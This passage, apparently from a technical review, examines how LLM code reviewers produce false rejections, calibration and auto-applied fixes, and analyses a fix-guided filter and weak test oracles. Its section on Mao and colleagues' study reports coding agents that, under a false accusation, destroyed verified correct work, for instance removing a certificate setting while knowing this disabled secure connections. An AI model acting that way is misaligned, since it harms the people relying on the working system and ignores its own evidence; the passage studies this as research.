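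So the rise from Jin and Chen's 38–75% to Farrag's 99.5% does not measure progress. The models are newer, but the question also changed, from whether the model named the fault's category to whether it found the fault's location. Farrag's figure also covers mostly small planted faults in short functions. The 79 faulty programs that the benchmarks had labeled correct are a harder test. Farrag confirmed 39 of them by following up rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer that rejected the program had named the defect. In the other ten, the reviewers were right to reject the program but gave a different reason.

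These percentages cover only explanations of correct rejections, but someone who receives a NO doesn't yet know whether it is correct. If 10 in 100 programs are buggy, Farrag's adjudicated rates imply that about a third of rejections concern correct code, so only about 65% of the explanations identify a real defect. The rest describe a fault that doesn't exist, and a fluent description of such a fault can be hard to tell from a description of a real fault without testing it.

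### When the verdict comes before the reasoning

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model that doesn't reason privately, such as GPT-4o, gives its verdict before its explanation, it can't have used that explanation to reach the verdict.

Sometimes a model's explanation contradicts the verdict it has just given. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first, and in that format Gemma 4 31B accepted a module that was supposed to compute XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match. The model then worked through the cases and concluded, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." Mahmud found 15 such reversals, and all 15 verdicts were correct when the format put the reason first.

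Jin and Chen, whose prompts use the same order, found the same kind of contradiction. With the explain-and-fix prompt on MBPP, a benchmark of 1,066 programs, the number of explanations that were unclear or contradicted the verdict was 17 for GPT-4o, 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it answered NO and then described code that met the requirement. In most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, it answered YES and then listed faults. GPT-4o also judged whether each explanation agreed with the verdict, including for its own explanations, but it did not check which was right.

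Mahmud's step-by-step prompt, which cut false rejections for some models, added an instruction to trace the design and moved the reason before the verdict. Mahmud also tested each change alone on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Moving the reason first raised average accuracy by 7.9 points. Adding the instruction to trace, with the verdict still first, roughly tripled the length of the answers and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. Making both changes raised it by 13.2 points.

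This is strong evidence that an explanation written after the verdict does little to improve it. But putting the reason first can also make a reviewer more lenient. It raised GPT-4.1's false-acceptance rate from 1.8% to 10.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.6% to 13.2%. For models that reason privately before they answer, the order of the visible text made little difference.

If a model's explanation contradicts its verdict, the contradiction is worth acting on, because one of them must be wrong. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a model that has already written NO will usually go on to write reasons for NO.

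### How sure the reviewer says it is

A reviewer can also state its confidence as a number. These numbers are *calibrated* if, for instance, verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If they are, a pipeline could accept the confident verdicts and test only the others.

Mahmud asked the twelve hardware reviewers for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict. The models that answered briefly were badly overconfident. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 1 on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on 48. Mahmud describes the models that reason at length as well calibrated. Their average confidence was closer to their accuracy, though Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini were underconfident by 7 and 9 points.

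To decide which verdicts to check, a team needs confidence to be lower on the wrong ones, not just a good average. One measure that helps is the *Brier score*, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A reviewer with accuracy *p* would score *p*(1 − *p*) if it gave confidence *p* every time. If its actual score is no lower, its stated confidence was no more useful, by this measure, than knowing its overall accuracy.

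| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Brier score | Score for always stating *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 90% | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 100% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| o4-mini | 90.8% | 82% | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 98% | 0.156 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 95% | 0.272 | 0.211 |

The last column is calculated here from Mahmud's accuracies, so it uses a value of *p* that nobody would know exactly in advance. Only three of the twelve models beat it, all by small margins: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks well calibrated mainly because it was almost always certain and almost always right.

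A confidence threshold can flag some wrong verdicts and miss others. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted a faulty shift register with a confidence of only 0.60, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent that module to a simulator. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier with a confidence of 0.98 because it had misapplied a rule about bit widths, and that verdict would have passed the same threshold.

Another possible confidence score is the share of five votes that go to the winning verdict. For the three models that Mahmud sampled repeatedly, it did slightly better than stated confidence, with Brier scores of 0.025 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.055 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.146 for GPT-5.4, but it requires five reviews. Some systems also expose the probability that a model assigns to the verdict token, which Mahmud didn't measure. Farrag lists confidence thresholds among the methods still untested for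 this kind of review. One hardware benchmark is limited evidence, but it gives little reason to skip a test when a model is confident in its verdict.

### What happens when software acts on a wrong NO

A person who reads a wrong NO may lose a few minutes, but a pipeline that automatically applies the proposed fix can break the program.

Farrag ran the fixes that came with 406 rejections of audited "correct" programs. Of these, 50 failed the tests and 21 didn't run at all, so 17.5% of the fixes broke a program that had passed. Among the broken fixes, 17 changed the function's name or return type, and 4 imported a package that wasn't available. After adjudication removed the programs that were faulty, 121 fixes remained, and 35 (28.9%) broke the program. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14.1% to 43.7%, because the fixes cover only 57 programs.

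The rate rose because the fixes to faulty programs were less harmful. By subtraction, 36 of those 285 fixes, or about 13%, failed the tests or didn't run. The fixes that passed may still have been harmful, because some tasks have only three test assertions.

Whether applying every fix does more good than harm depends on how many programs are buggy. If 10 in 100 are buggy, then at the adjudicated rates the reviewer wrongly rejects about 5.3 correct programs, and its fixes break about 1.5 of them. About 9.2 of its fixes to the buggy programs pass their tests. If only 2 in 100 are buggy, the fixes break about 1.7 programs and repair about 1.8, so there is almost no net benefit. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because most of the bugs in Farrag's set were planted and easy to find.

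Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured the same trade-off. They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex. One model wrote a draft, and a reviewer then returned a final program without running anything. Claude Opus 4.7's drafts passed the hidden tests on 91.4% of the problems before GPT-5.5 reviewed them and on 82.8% afterward. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 failing drafts and broke 13 working ones. In one of the 13, it replaced a working method for finding a running median with a different data structure, and the new version failed.

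In the opposite pairing, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts and raised the share of problems passed from 71.6% to 89.7%, fixing 26 drafts and breaking 5. GPT-5.5 raised its own pass rate to 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7's review of its own drafts left its pass rate unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.7 may be the better reviewer, but the comparison is uneven because the two models reviewed very different drafts. Only 10 of Claude Opus 4.7's drafts were wrong, so GPT-5.5 could fix at most 10 and could break 106. Claude Opus 4.7 had 33 of GPT-5.5's drafts to fix. GPT-5.5 also broke a smaller share of its own working drafts (6 of 83) than of Claude Opus 4.7's (13 of 106), so the reviewer alone doesn't explain the damage.

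The prompt probably made the problem worse. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always return a complete final program, so there was no separate decision about whether to change anything. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that decision as its own step.

A wrong verdict can also reach the agent that wrote the code, which then has to decide whether to defend its work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, studied a harsher version of this. In each of their 365 tasks, an agent started from verifiably correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session, and then received a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The files available to the agent supported the work, but the facts that would have refuted the claim were on systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

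Fourteen models did these tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code. The share of runs in which they damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax M2.7. In one task, a manager blamed a web server's certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. When the stronger models caused damage, they had often first cited the evidence against the change.

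Averaged across all the models, agents were less likely to defend work they had completed and verified in the same session than inherited work with saved evidence.

These rates don't measure the chance that a coding agent will ruin correct code after a bad review, because Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that no local check could settle the claim. Some tasks also added pressure from a superior or repeated the accusation. A coding agent can usually test a reviewer's complaint about a short function, but if it doesn't, it is in much the same position as the agents in the study.

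When Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 across four agent programs. Blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them reduced the share to 11.9%. All the accusations were false, so the experiment can't show how often these rules would block a repair the code needed.

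### What false reports do to the people who read them

Open-source maintainers have had to deal with large numbers of unchecked verdicts. The curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to Agarwal, it permanently closed this *bug bounty* after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, the company HackerOne also paused its Internet Bug Bounty, saying that AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could handle.

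A bounty attracts people who hope to be paid for a lucky guess, so the 5% is weak evidence of how accurate a careful user's model would be. It does show what happens when reports are easy to produce and hard to check. Agarwal's campaign cost about $250 in subscriptions, not counting labor, and produced roughly 171 candidate flaws. Agarwal's process discarded about 79% of them before anyone outside had to read them, but someone less careful could have sent them all.

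Farrag cites a study of the review tool CodeRabbit, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin and colleagues, 2026), which found that developers in open-source projects also rejected most of the tool's comments on ordinary code changes. Developers may reject a correct comment because they think it too minor to act on. But if they get used to dismissing comments, they may also dismiss one that reports a real bug.

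## How the fix-guided filter reaches its decision

The fix-guided filter is meant to catch false rejections before a developer reads them or a pipeline acts on them. Jin and Chen built it for the explain-and-fix prompt, which had produced the most false rejections. It runs right after the reviewer answers and acts only on a NO that comes with a fix. A YES goes through unchecked, so the filter can't catch a bug that the reviewer missed.

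### The procedure

The filter takes the last block of code in the reviewer's answer as the proposed fix. A model then uses the requirement and its examples to write extra inputs, and is instructed to stay within what the requirement allows. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o for this step regardless of which model was the reviewer, to keep the filter consistent.

```text
if the verdict is YES, or the answer contains no fix:
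    keep the verdict and stop

fix    = the last block of code in the answer
inputs = extra inputs that a model writes from the requirement

run the original and the fix on the tests
if both pass, run both on the inputs as well

if both fail, on a test or on an input:
    repeat up to K = 2 times:
        show the reviewer the failed tests and ask again
        compare the programs on the benchmark's tests alone
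        stop if this settles the verdict
    if nothing has settled it, keep NO
otherwise:
    take the verdict from the table
```

| Original | Fix | Verdict after the filter | Jin and Chen's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, same outputs on the generated inputs | YES | The fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | YES | "Over-repair": the fix damaged working code |
| Fails | Passes | NO | The fix repaired a real fault |
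| Fails | Fails | NO, unless asking again changes it | The generated inputs go beyond the requirement, or the fix is still wrong |
| Passes | Passes, different outputs on the generated inputs | NO in the released code | Not in their list |

A program fails a test if it returns the wrong value, raises an error or doesn't finish. The generated inputs have no trusted expected values, so on those a program fails only if it raises an error or doesn't finish. If both the original code and the proposed fix run, the filter compares their outputs.

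The paper's list of cases leaves out the last row, where both programs pass the tests but then disagree on a generated input. When Farrag ran the released code on 195 rejections of audited "correct" Python programs, 82 ended in this row, more than in any other. The code kept the NO in all 82, and also in 16 cases where the runs were inconclusive.

In the released code, the rule that reverses a NO when the fix fails is optional, and Farrag switched it on. The released code also takes the last block of code in an answer, which can be the wrong text, for instance if the answer ends with a transcript of a sample run. Farrag's own extraction method, which skipped transcripts, chose different code in 5 answers.

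### Two rejections worked through

The greatest-common-divisor function that Claude Haiku rejected in Farrag's study is one of the defective programs in QuixBugs:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

As described in Haiku's explanation, `gcd(35, 21)` leads to `gcd(14, 21)`, which keeps calling itself with the same arguments until Python raises a recursion error. The second argument never changes, so every call with a nonzero second argument ends in the same error.

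Haiku's fix changes the last line to `return gcd(b, a % b)`. The calls are now `gcd(35, 21)`, `gcd(21, 14)`, `gcd(14, 7)` and `gcd(7, 0)`, which return 7. The original code fails and the fixed code passes, so the filter keeps the NO verdict.

The filter could reach the same decision without any tests, because it can detect a crash on a generated input without knowing the expected value. But without tests, it would get this wrong if every generated input had 0 as its second argument. Both programs return 7 for `gcd(7, 0)`, for example, so the filter would find identical behavior and reverse a correct NO.

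For a needless fix, take a function that should return `True` if `y` is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar and `False` otherwise. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. This version is correct:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the reviewer answers NO because it thinks the code must check for 400 first, and proposes this:

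```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

Both programs pass the tests, which require `False` for 2023 and `True` for 2024 and 2000. On the generated inputs, both return `False` for 1900 and 2100 and `True` for 1600. The filter therefore correctly changes the verdict from NO to YES. Comparing the programs on 400 consecutive years would cover every possibility, because both outputs depend only on the remainder when `y` is divided by 400.

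The example is invented, but Jin and Chen reported in 2025 that models asked for a fix do propose needless changes to code that is already correct. The filter relies on many of those changes having no effect when the code runs.

### When a reversal is wrong

A NO with a fix implies that the original program is wrong and the fixed one is right. If both claims are true, the programs must behave differently on some valid input. So if they behave the same on every valid input, at least one claim is false, and the programs are either both right or both wrong. In that case, the filter assumes that both are right.

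The following version of the leap-year function leaves out the rule about centuries:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0
```

It passes the three tests, for 2023, 2024 and 2000. But it returns `True` for 1900, so NO is the right verdict. Each of these fixes could still make the filter reverse it:

| What the fix returns | Result of the comparison | Verdict after the filter |
|---|---|---|
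| `abs(y) % 4 == 0` | Same output as the original on every integer | YES |
| `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` | Fails the test for 2000, which the original passes | YES |
| The full leap-year rule, but an error for years below 1 | Raises an error on the generated input 0, where the original returns `True` | YES |

A reviewer might propose `abs(y)` to handle negative years. This fix changes nothing, since −4 % 4 is 0 just as 4 % 4 is. That shows only that this fix was unnecessary, and the program still needs a different one. Generating more inputs wouldn't help, because the two programs agree on every input. Only a test with a known answer for a year like 1900 would expose the bug.

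A reviewer that proposes excluding all years divisible by 100 has found the real bug, and its explanation may even say that 1900 wasn't a leap year. But its fix omits the exception for years divisible by 400, so it returns `False` for 2000 and fails a test. The failure shows that the fix is wrong, but it isn't evidence about whether the original code is wrong. Including 1900 among the generated inputs wouldn't change the outcome, because the filter runs the tests first and rejects the verdict when the fix fails one.

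The filter would do better here without the test for 2000. Both programs would then pass the remaining tests, but a generated input of 1900 or 2000 would make their outputs differ, so the filter would keep the NO. A good test can therefore cause a wrong reversal if it exposes a mistake in the fix but not the one in the original.

A fix can also fail for reasons unrelated to the complaint, for example because it renames the function. Such a failure is not evidence that the original code works.

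The fix with the full leap-year rule is right for every year from 1 onward and raises an error for anything lower. Suppose the generated inputs include 0 but no year that exposes the bug. The original returns `True` for 0 and the fix raises an error, so the filter treats the fix as a failure. It rejects a correct NO and a good fix because the reviewer added an input check. Of the 23 reversals that Farrag attributes to a failed fix, 3 came from errors on generated inputs and 20 from failed tests.

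### What keeping the NO depends on

If the original code fails a valid test with the right expected value, it is wrong whether or not the fix works. If the fix passes, that shows that some program can pass the test and that the test setup isn't broken, but it doesn't show that the expected value is right.

The filter can keep a wrong verdict when the benchmark's expected output is wrong. In the faulty MBPP exercise about factorials, the right answer for an input of 5 is 5, but the benchmark expects 4. Suppose a program returns 5, and a reviewer relying on the benchmark's example rejects it and supplies code that returns 4. The original fails the test and the fix passes, so the filter keeps the reviewer's NO even though the original program does what the description asks.

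An invalid generated input can have the same effect. The requirement for `is_leap` doesn't include accepting text, and the correct function raises an error if it receives the string `"2024"` instead of the number 2024. If a reviewer's fix first converts the input to an integer, the fix runs and the original fails, so the filter keeps the NO verdict.

This kind of mistake seems to have been the exception in Farrag's replication. In 35 of the 195 rejections, the supposedly correct program failed on a generated input that the fix ran on. When Farrag replayed these cases, most of the inputs were valid, and the program really was wrong.

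The case missing from the paper's list is harder to judge, because a difference in outputs doesn't show which program is wrong. Suppose the tests cover only 2023 and 2024, and the reviewer proposes the fix that excludes all years divisible by 100. If the original is the correct function, a generated input of 2000 gives `True` for the original and `False` for the fix. If the original is the buggy function, an input of 1900 gives the same two outputs. The filter keeps the NO both times, which is wrong for the correct function and right for the buggy one. Telling the two apart requires knowing which years are leap years.

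The filter therefore keeps the NO here by default, which was mostly a good choice in Farrag's replication. The input was valid in 64 of the 82 cases. In those 64, the requirement supported the fix's output 57 times and the original's only twice, even though the benchmark had labeled all the originals correct.

### When both programs fail

A fix can leave the original fault in place. Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, discuss a QuixBugs function called `bitcount`, which should count the 1s in the binary form of a number:

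```python
def bitcount(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n ^= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For `n` = 1, the loop computes 1 ^ 0, which is 1 again, so it never ends. Replacing `^=` with `&=` fixes this by clearing the lowest 1 on each pass.

When Sobania and colleagues told ChatGPT that the function seemed to loop forever on input 1, it agreed and offered four replacements. One added a check for 0 and another changed the loop condition to `n > 0`, but both kept the faulty line and still looped forever. The other two were complete rewrites that worked.

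The rule for extracting the fix can change which case applies. If the filter took one of the ineffective replacements as the proposed fix, both programs would time out on input 1, and the filter would ask the reviewer again. If it had ChatGPT's whole answer, it would take the last of the four functions, which works, and keep the NO immediately.

If both the original program and the proposed fix fail a trustworthy test, the original is wrong and the NO is correct. Asking the model again may produce a better fix, but the verdict could only change from correct to wrong. If both programs fail on a generated input, the input may be invalid, which is why Jin and Chen fall back on the benchmark's tests. Keeping the NO after two unsuccessful rounds is again a default, because two failures on a doubtful input are not evidence that the original is wrong.

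### Why most reversals could still be right

None of this makes the reversal rules useless. Their value depends on how often correct and buggy programs produce the result that triggers them.

Suppose that 35 of 100 rejected programs are correct, which is about the share implied by Farrag's adjudicated rates when 10 programs in 100 are buggy. Suppose also that 30% of these correct programs receive a fix that changes nothing, and that 1% of the buggy ones pass the tests and receive such a fix. The filter then reverses 10.5 rejections of correct programs and 0.65 rejections of buggy ones, so about 94% of its reversals are right. If the figure for buggy programs were 10% instead of 1%, the filter would reverse 6.5 rejections of buggy programs, and only about 62% of its reversals would be right.

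Some evidence supports expecting the lower figure when bugs are easy to find. In Farrag's study, when reviewers correctly rejected a program from the benchmark's buggy set, their fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, so few of those fixes can have left the program unchanged. But most of those bugs were deliberately planted. The greater danger is that a reviewer rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason, as happened with some faulty programs that the benchmarks had labeled correct.

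The rule for failed fixes relies on a different assumption, that reviewers break correct code more often than they repair a real bug badly. This is plausible for simple bugs. But the filter reverses a NO only if the original program passed the tests, so it can wrongly accept a buggy program only when the tests missed the bug. Such bugs are often subtle, and a reviewer that notices one may well repair it badly. This rule therefore seems less trustworthy than the other main reversal rule.

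A fix also may not test the complaint that came with it. Suppose the reviewer objects to the buggy leap-year function only because of negative years, but rewrites the whole function and happens to include the full rule. The two programs then return different results for 1900, so the filter keeps the NO. The verdict is right, but the complaint is baseless, and a developer who reads it will look for the bug in the wrong place.

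Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) propose a control for this in *CIVER*. A valid complaint should no longer apply after a repair aimed at the fault, but should still apply after an unrelated change. For example, adding a missing null check should resolve a complaint about it, but editing another function should not. They point out that the fix-guided filter has no such control. Their own system trains a model to score the complaint against each version of the code, so it doesn't settle the question by running the programs either.

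### Where the idea comes from

Jin and Chen cite generate-and-validate program repair as an inspiration. In that approach, a tool proposes changes to a faulty program and accepts one only if the changed program passes the tests. However, a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), Xiong, Liu and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the tests and "correct" only if it fixes the bug and changes nothing else. One of their examples is a patch that stopped a chart-drawing method from crashing by making it return before it drew anything. It passed because the tests checked only for crashes.

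Xiong and colleagues looked for such patches by comparing how the original and patched programs ran on the existing tests and on newly generated inputs. They expected a correct patch to change the program's behavior on failing tests but mostly preserve it on passing ones. In a set of 139 patches, their method rejected 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones.

Program repair starts with a failing test, so the original program is known to be faulty. The fix-guided filter, by contrast, reverses a NO only when the original has passed every test. By Xiong and colleagues' reasoning, even a correct repair should change little on those tests. Similar behavior on passing tests therefore counts in a patch's favor in program repair, but the filter can dismiss a fix because of it. Distinguishing a good repair from a needless one requires an input that triggers the fault.

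Running programs to see whether they agree also has a precedent in code generation. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write many solutions to a problem and tests for them. They grouped the solutions that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests passed. Two solutions that pass the same three tests score 6, which beats a single solution that passes four. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, choosing a solution this way raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%.

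CodeT assumes that the model writes its solutions independently and that wrong solutions rarely agree by chance. A fix is an edited copy of the original, so the independence assumption doesn't hold for the filter. For example, the leap-year tests `y % 4 == 0` and `abs(y) % 4 == 0` both wrongly return true for 1900 because the reviewer copied the mistake into the fix.

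## The tests and inputs that decide the outcome

The fix-guided filter reverses a NO when the original program passes its tests and the fix either behaves the same or fails. Both checks depend on the oracle, meaning the tests, their expected values and the generated inputs. Jin and Chen warn that two different programs can look equivalent if the inputs miss the relevant behavior. The benchmark files they released had this problem and a more serious one.

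### Tests that never ran and tests that let bugs through

The released MBPP tests put three assertions for each task inside a function called `check`. An assertion is a statement that raises an error if a result isn't the expected one. For a task about finding the larger of two numbers, the test would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3, 5) == 5
    assert candidate(9, 2) == 9
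    assert candidate(4, 4) == 4
```

Farrag found that the released tests defined `check` but never called it, so every MBPP program that Python could load passed, including 252 buggy ones. The other 281 buggy programs failed only because they didn't load. When Farrag added the missing call, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the 533 "correct" copies failed too. As released, the filter relied only on the generated inputs for MBPP.

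Running the tests once on a program known to be wrong would have revealed the mistake. This precaution takes little effort and is useful to anyone who builds a check like this, because a suite that never runs looks the same as one that every program passes.

The HumanEval and QuixBugs tests ran, but 12 of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs and 35 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs passed them. The hidden check was empty for 34 QuixBugs tasks. All 40 buggy programs fail the QuixBugs project's own, fuller tests.

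HumanEval's tests let some wrong solutions pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to strengthen them. They gave ChatGPT the reference solution for each task, and it wrote about 30 inputs. A program then generated many more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected values came from running the reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

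One of the newly caught programs had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then put them in a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The output happened to be sorted in every original test, but it isn't when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

Farrag used the EvalPlus suites to audit the labels, but for 60 of the 91 MBPP tasks, the strongest usable oracle was still the three original assertions.

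### Patches that pass and still behave differently

Tests for large projects have the same weakness. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an agent must write patches to resolve real issues from 12 Python projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines three agents' patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the issue. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one of them.

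They then asked GPT-4o mini to write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the other way round. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. Users who had switched off automatic evaluation got an error about imaginary coordinates even when they created a point with only real coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

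A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior. For example, one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib concerned saving a figure and loading it again. It didn't specify whether the loaded figure should still have its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' patch kept the canvas available, while the agent's patch left the figure without it.

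Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Half of the 22 wrong patches they confirmed had passed all the developers' tests.

The 51 undecided cases are a problem for any filter that compares an original program with a fix. In Farrag's short functions, the requirement nearly always determined which of two outputs was right. In a real project, the requirement may often leave this undecided, and a filter that keeps the LLM's NO whenever the outputs differ would then keep many rejections that nobody can justify.

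### "Correct" programs that were wrong

EvalPlus takes its expected values from a reference solution, so that solution has to be right. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote them. Ten had faulty logic, five missed a special case and three were too slow. One of the ten checks whether a date is valid, and contains a condition like this:

```python
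if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The condition should reject day 31 only in months with 30 days. But Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31, 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the error.

Farrag's audit covered the 1,027 distinct programs in Jin and Chen's release. The stronger tests or a known counterexample contradicted the labels of 34 programs, or 3.3%. Another 27.2% didn't compile. Of the 34 contradicted labels, 29 were on programs marked correct. Farrag compared these 29 programs with their written requirements and found that 18 were defective. In 8 cases the requirement was ambiguous, and in 3 the stronger tests had the wrong expected output.

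The 79 faulty programs described earlier all passed this audit, so they are a separate group. Farrag found one while investigating disputed labels and another 36 by replaying the filter's generated inputs on both the Python programs and the Java translations. A re-examination added 2. Farrag then found 39 more by checking every supposedly correct program that at least one model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. A last check of programs rejected only under other prompts found 1 more.

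The reviewers' complaints and the filter's inputs exposed dozens of faults that the strongest public tests had missed. In most of the 82 rejections where the original and the fix gave different outputs, the input was valid and the requirement supported the fix. Those inputs included negative and fractional numbers, arrays with repeated values, text with non-ASCII characters, and integers too large for floating-point numbers to represent exactly. Python's floating-point numbers can't distinguish 2^53 from 2^53 + 1, so a function that converts its input to floating point can fail on integers that large even if it handles all other inputs correctly.

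A program and its tests can also share a mistake. The MBPP factorial task has both a wrong example and a wrong reference program. The program returns 6 for an input of 7, although 6! (720) is not divisible by 7. It still passed the audit. In another MBPP task, the EvalPlus reference had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check.

Expected values can also be too strict. One QuixBugs test accepted only an exact number, although the requirement allowed a small tolerance. A reviewer's fix failed the test because it returned a different number within that tolerance.

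### Tests written by a model

If there are no trustworthy tests, a model can write some. It has to choose inputs and predict the right output for each, and models are much better at choosing inputs. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right, but only 59.2% of its test suites had no wrong expected outputs.

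If the wrong outputs had been spread at random, about 34% (0.898^10) of the ten-test suites would have had no errors. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster in certain problems. This clustering makes it harder to outvote a wrong test with correct ones, because a model that misinterprets a problem will probably get several of its tests wrong in the same way. For example, if a model writes tests on the assumption that no century year is a leap year, the expected output for 2000, 2400 and 2800 will be `False`, and a correct function will fail all three tests.

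Chen and colleagues also measured how well the models revised their programs after running these tests. On HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the tests was more often correct than wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially solved 94.5% of the HumanEval problems, but only 87.2% after two rounds of revision with details of its failed tests. When it used the benchmark's tests instead of its own, it solved 97.6%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones surely predict outputs better, but a pipeline still needs a way to detect wrong tests.

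The fix-guided filter avoids part of this problem because it takes only inputs from the model, not expected outputs.

Showing the model the code it is supposed to test can make its tests worse, because the model may treat the code's behavior as intended. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the fixed version. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, meaning that they passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, and only 2.98% caught the bug. Reasoning models tended to write more misguided tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

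The obvious remedy is to hide the code from the test writer. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026), models wrote expected results for real Java bugs from the requirement alone. These results matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program's actual behavior, as a tester would want, but accuracy varied a lot between bugs and between models. Hiding the code doesn't help if the test writer and the reviewer misread the requirement in the same way, which is more likely if they are the same model.

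A generated test can also be correct and still miss the bug. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes tests that reach the faulty line but lack the boundary value or combination of settings that would trigger the fault. *Coverage*, the usual measure of a suite's thoroughness, doesn't reveal this because it is only the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The four tests of `before` in the first section had full line coverage but missed its bug.

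Coverage doesn't measure whether expected values are correct either. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) notes that a coverage tool may count the lines that ran before an assertion failed, so a test with a wrong expected value can still raise the score. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that higher coverage went with better bug detection when models wrote tests from bug-free code. But coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests would catch a bug already in the code, which is the situation a reviewer faces when the verdict matters most.

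### Generated inputs that mean nothing

A check can go wrong even when the model supplies only the inputs, as happened in Farrag's replication. Several QuixBugs programs work on graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges), and their functions expect either node objects or a dictionary that gives a length for each pair of nodes. The filter passed its inputs in JSON, a plain text format that can't directly represent either, so the functions received malformed data.

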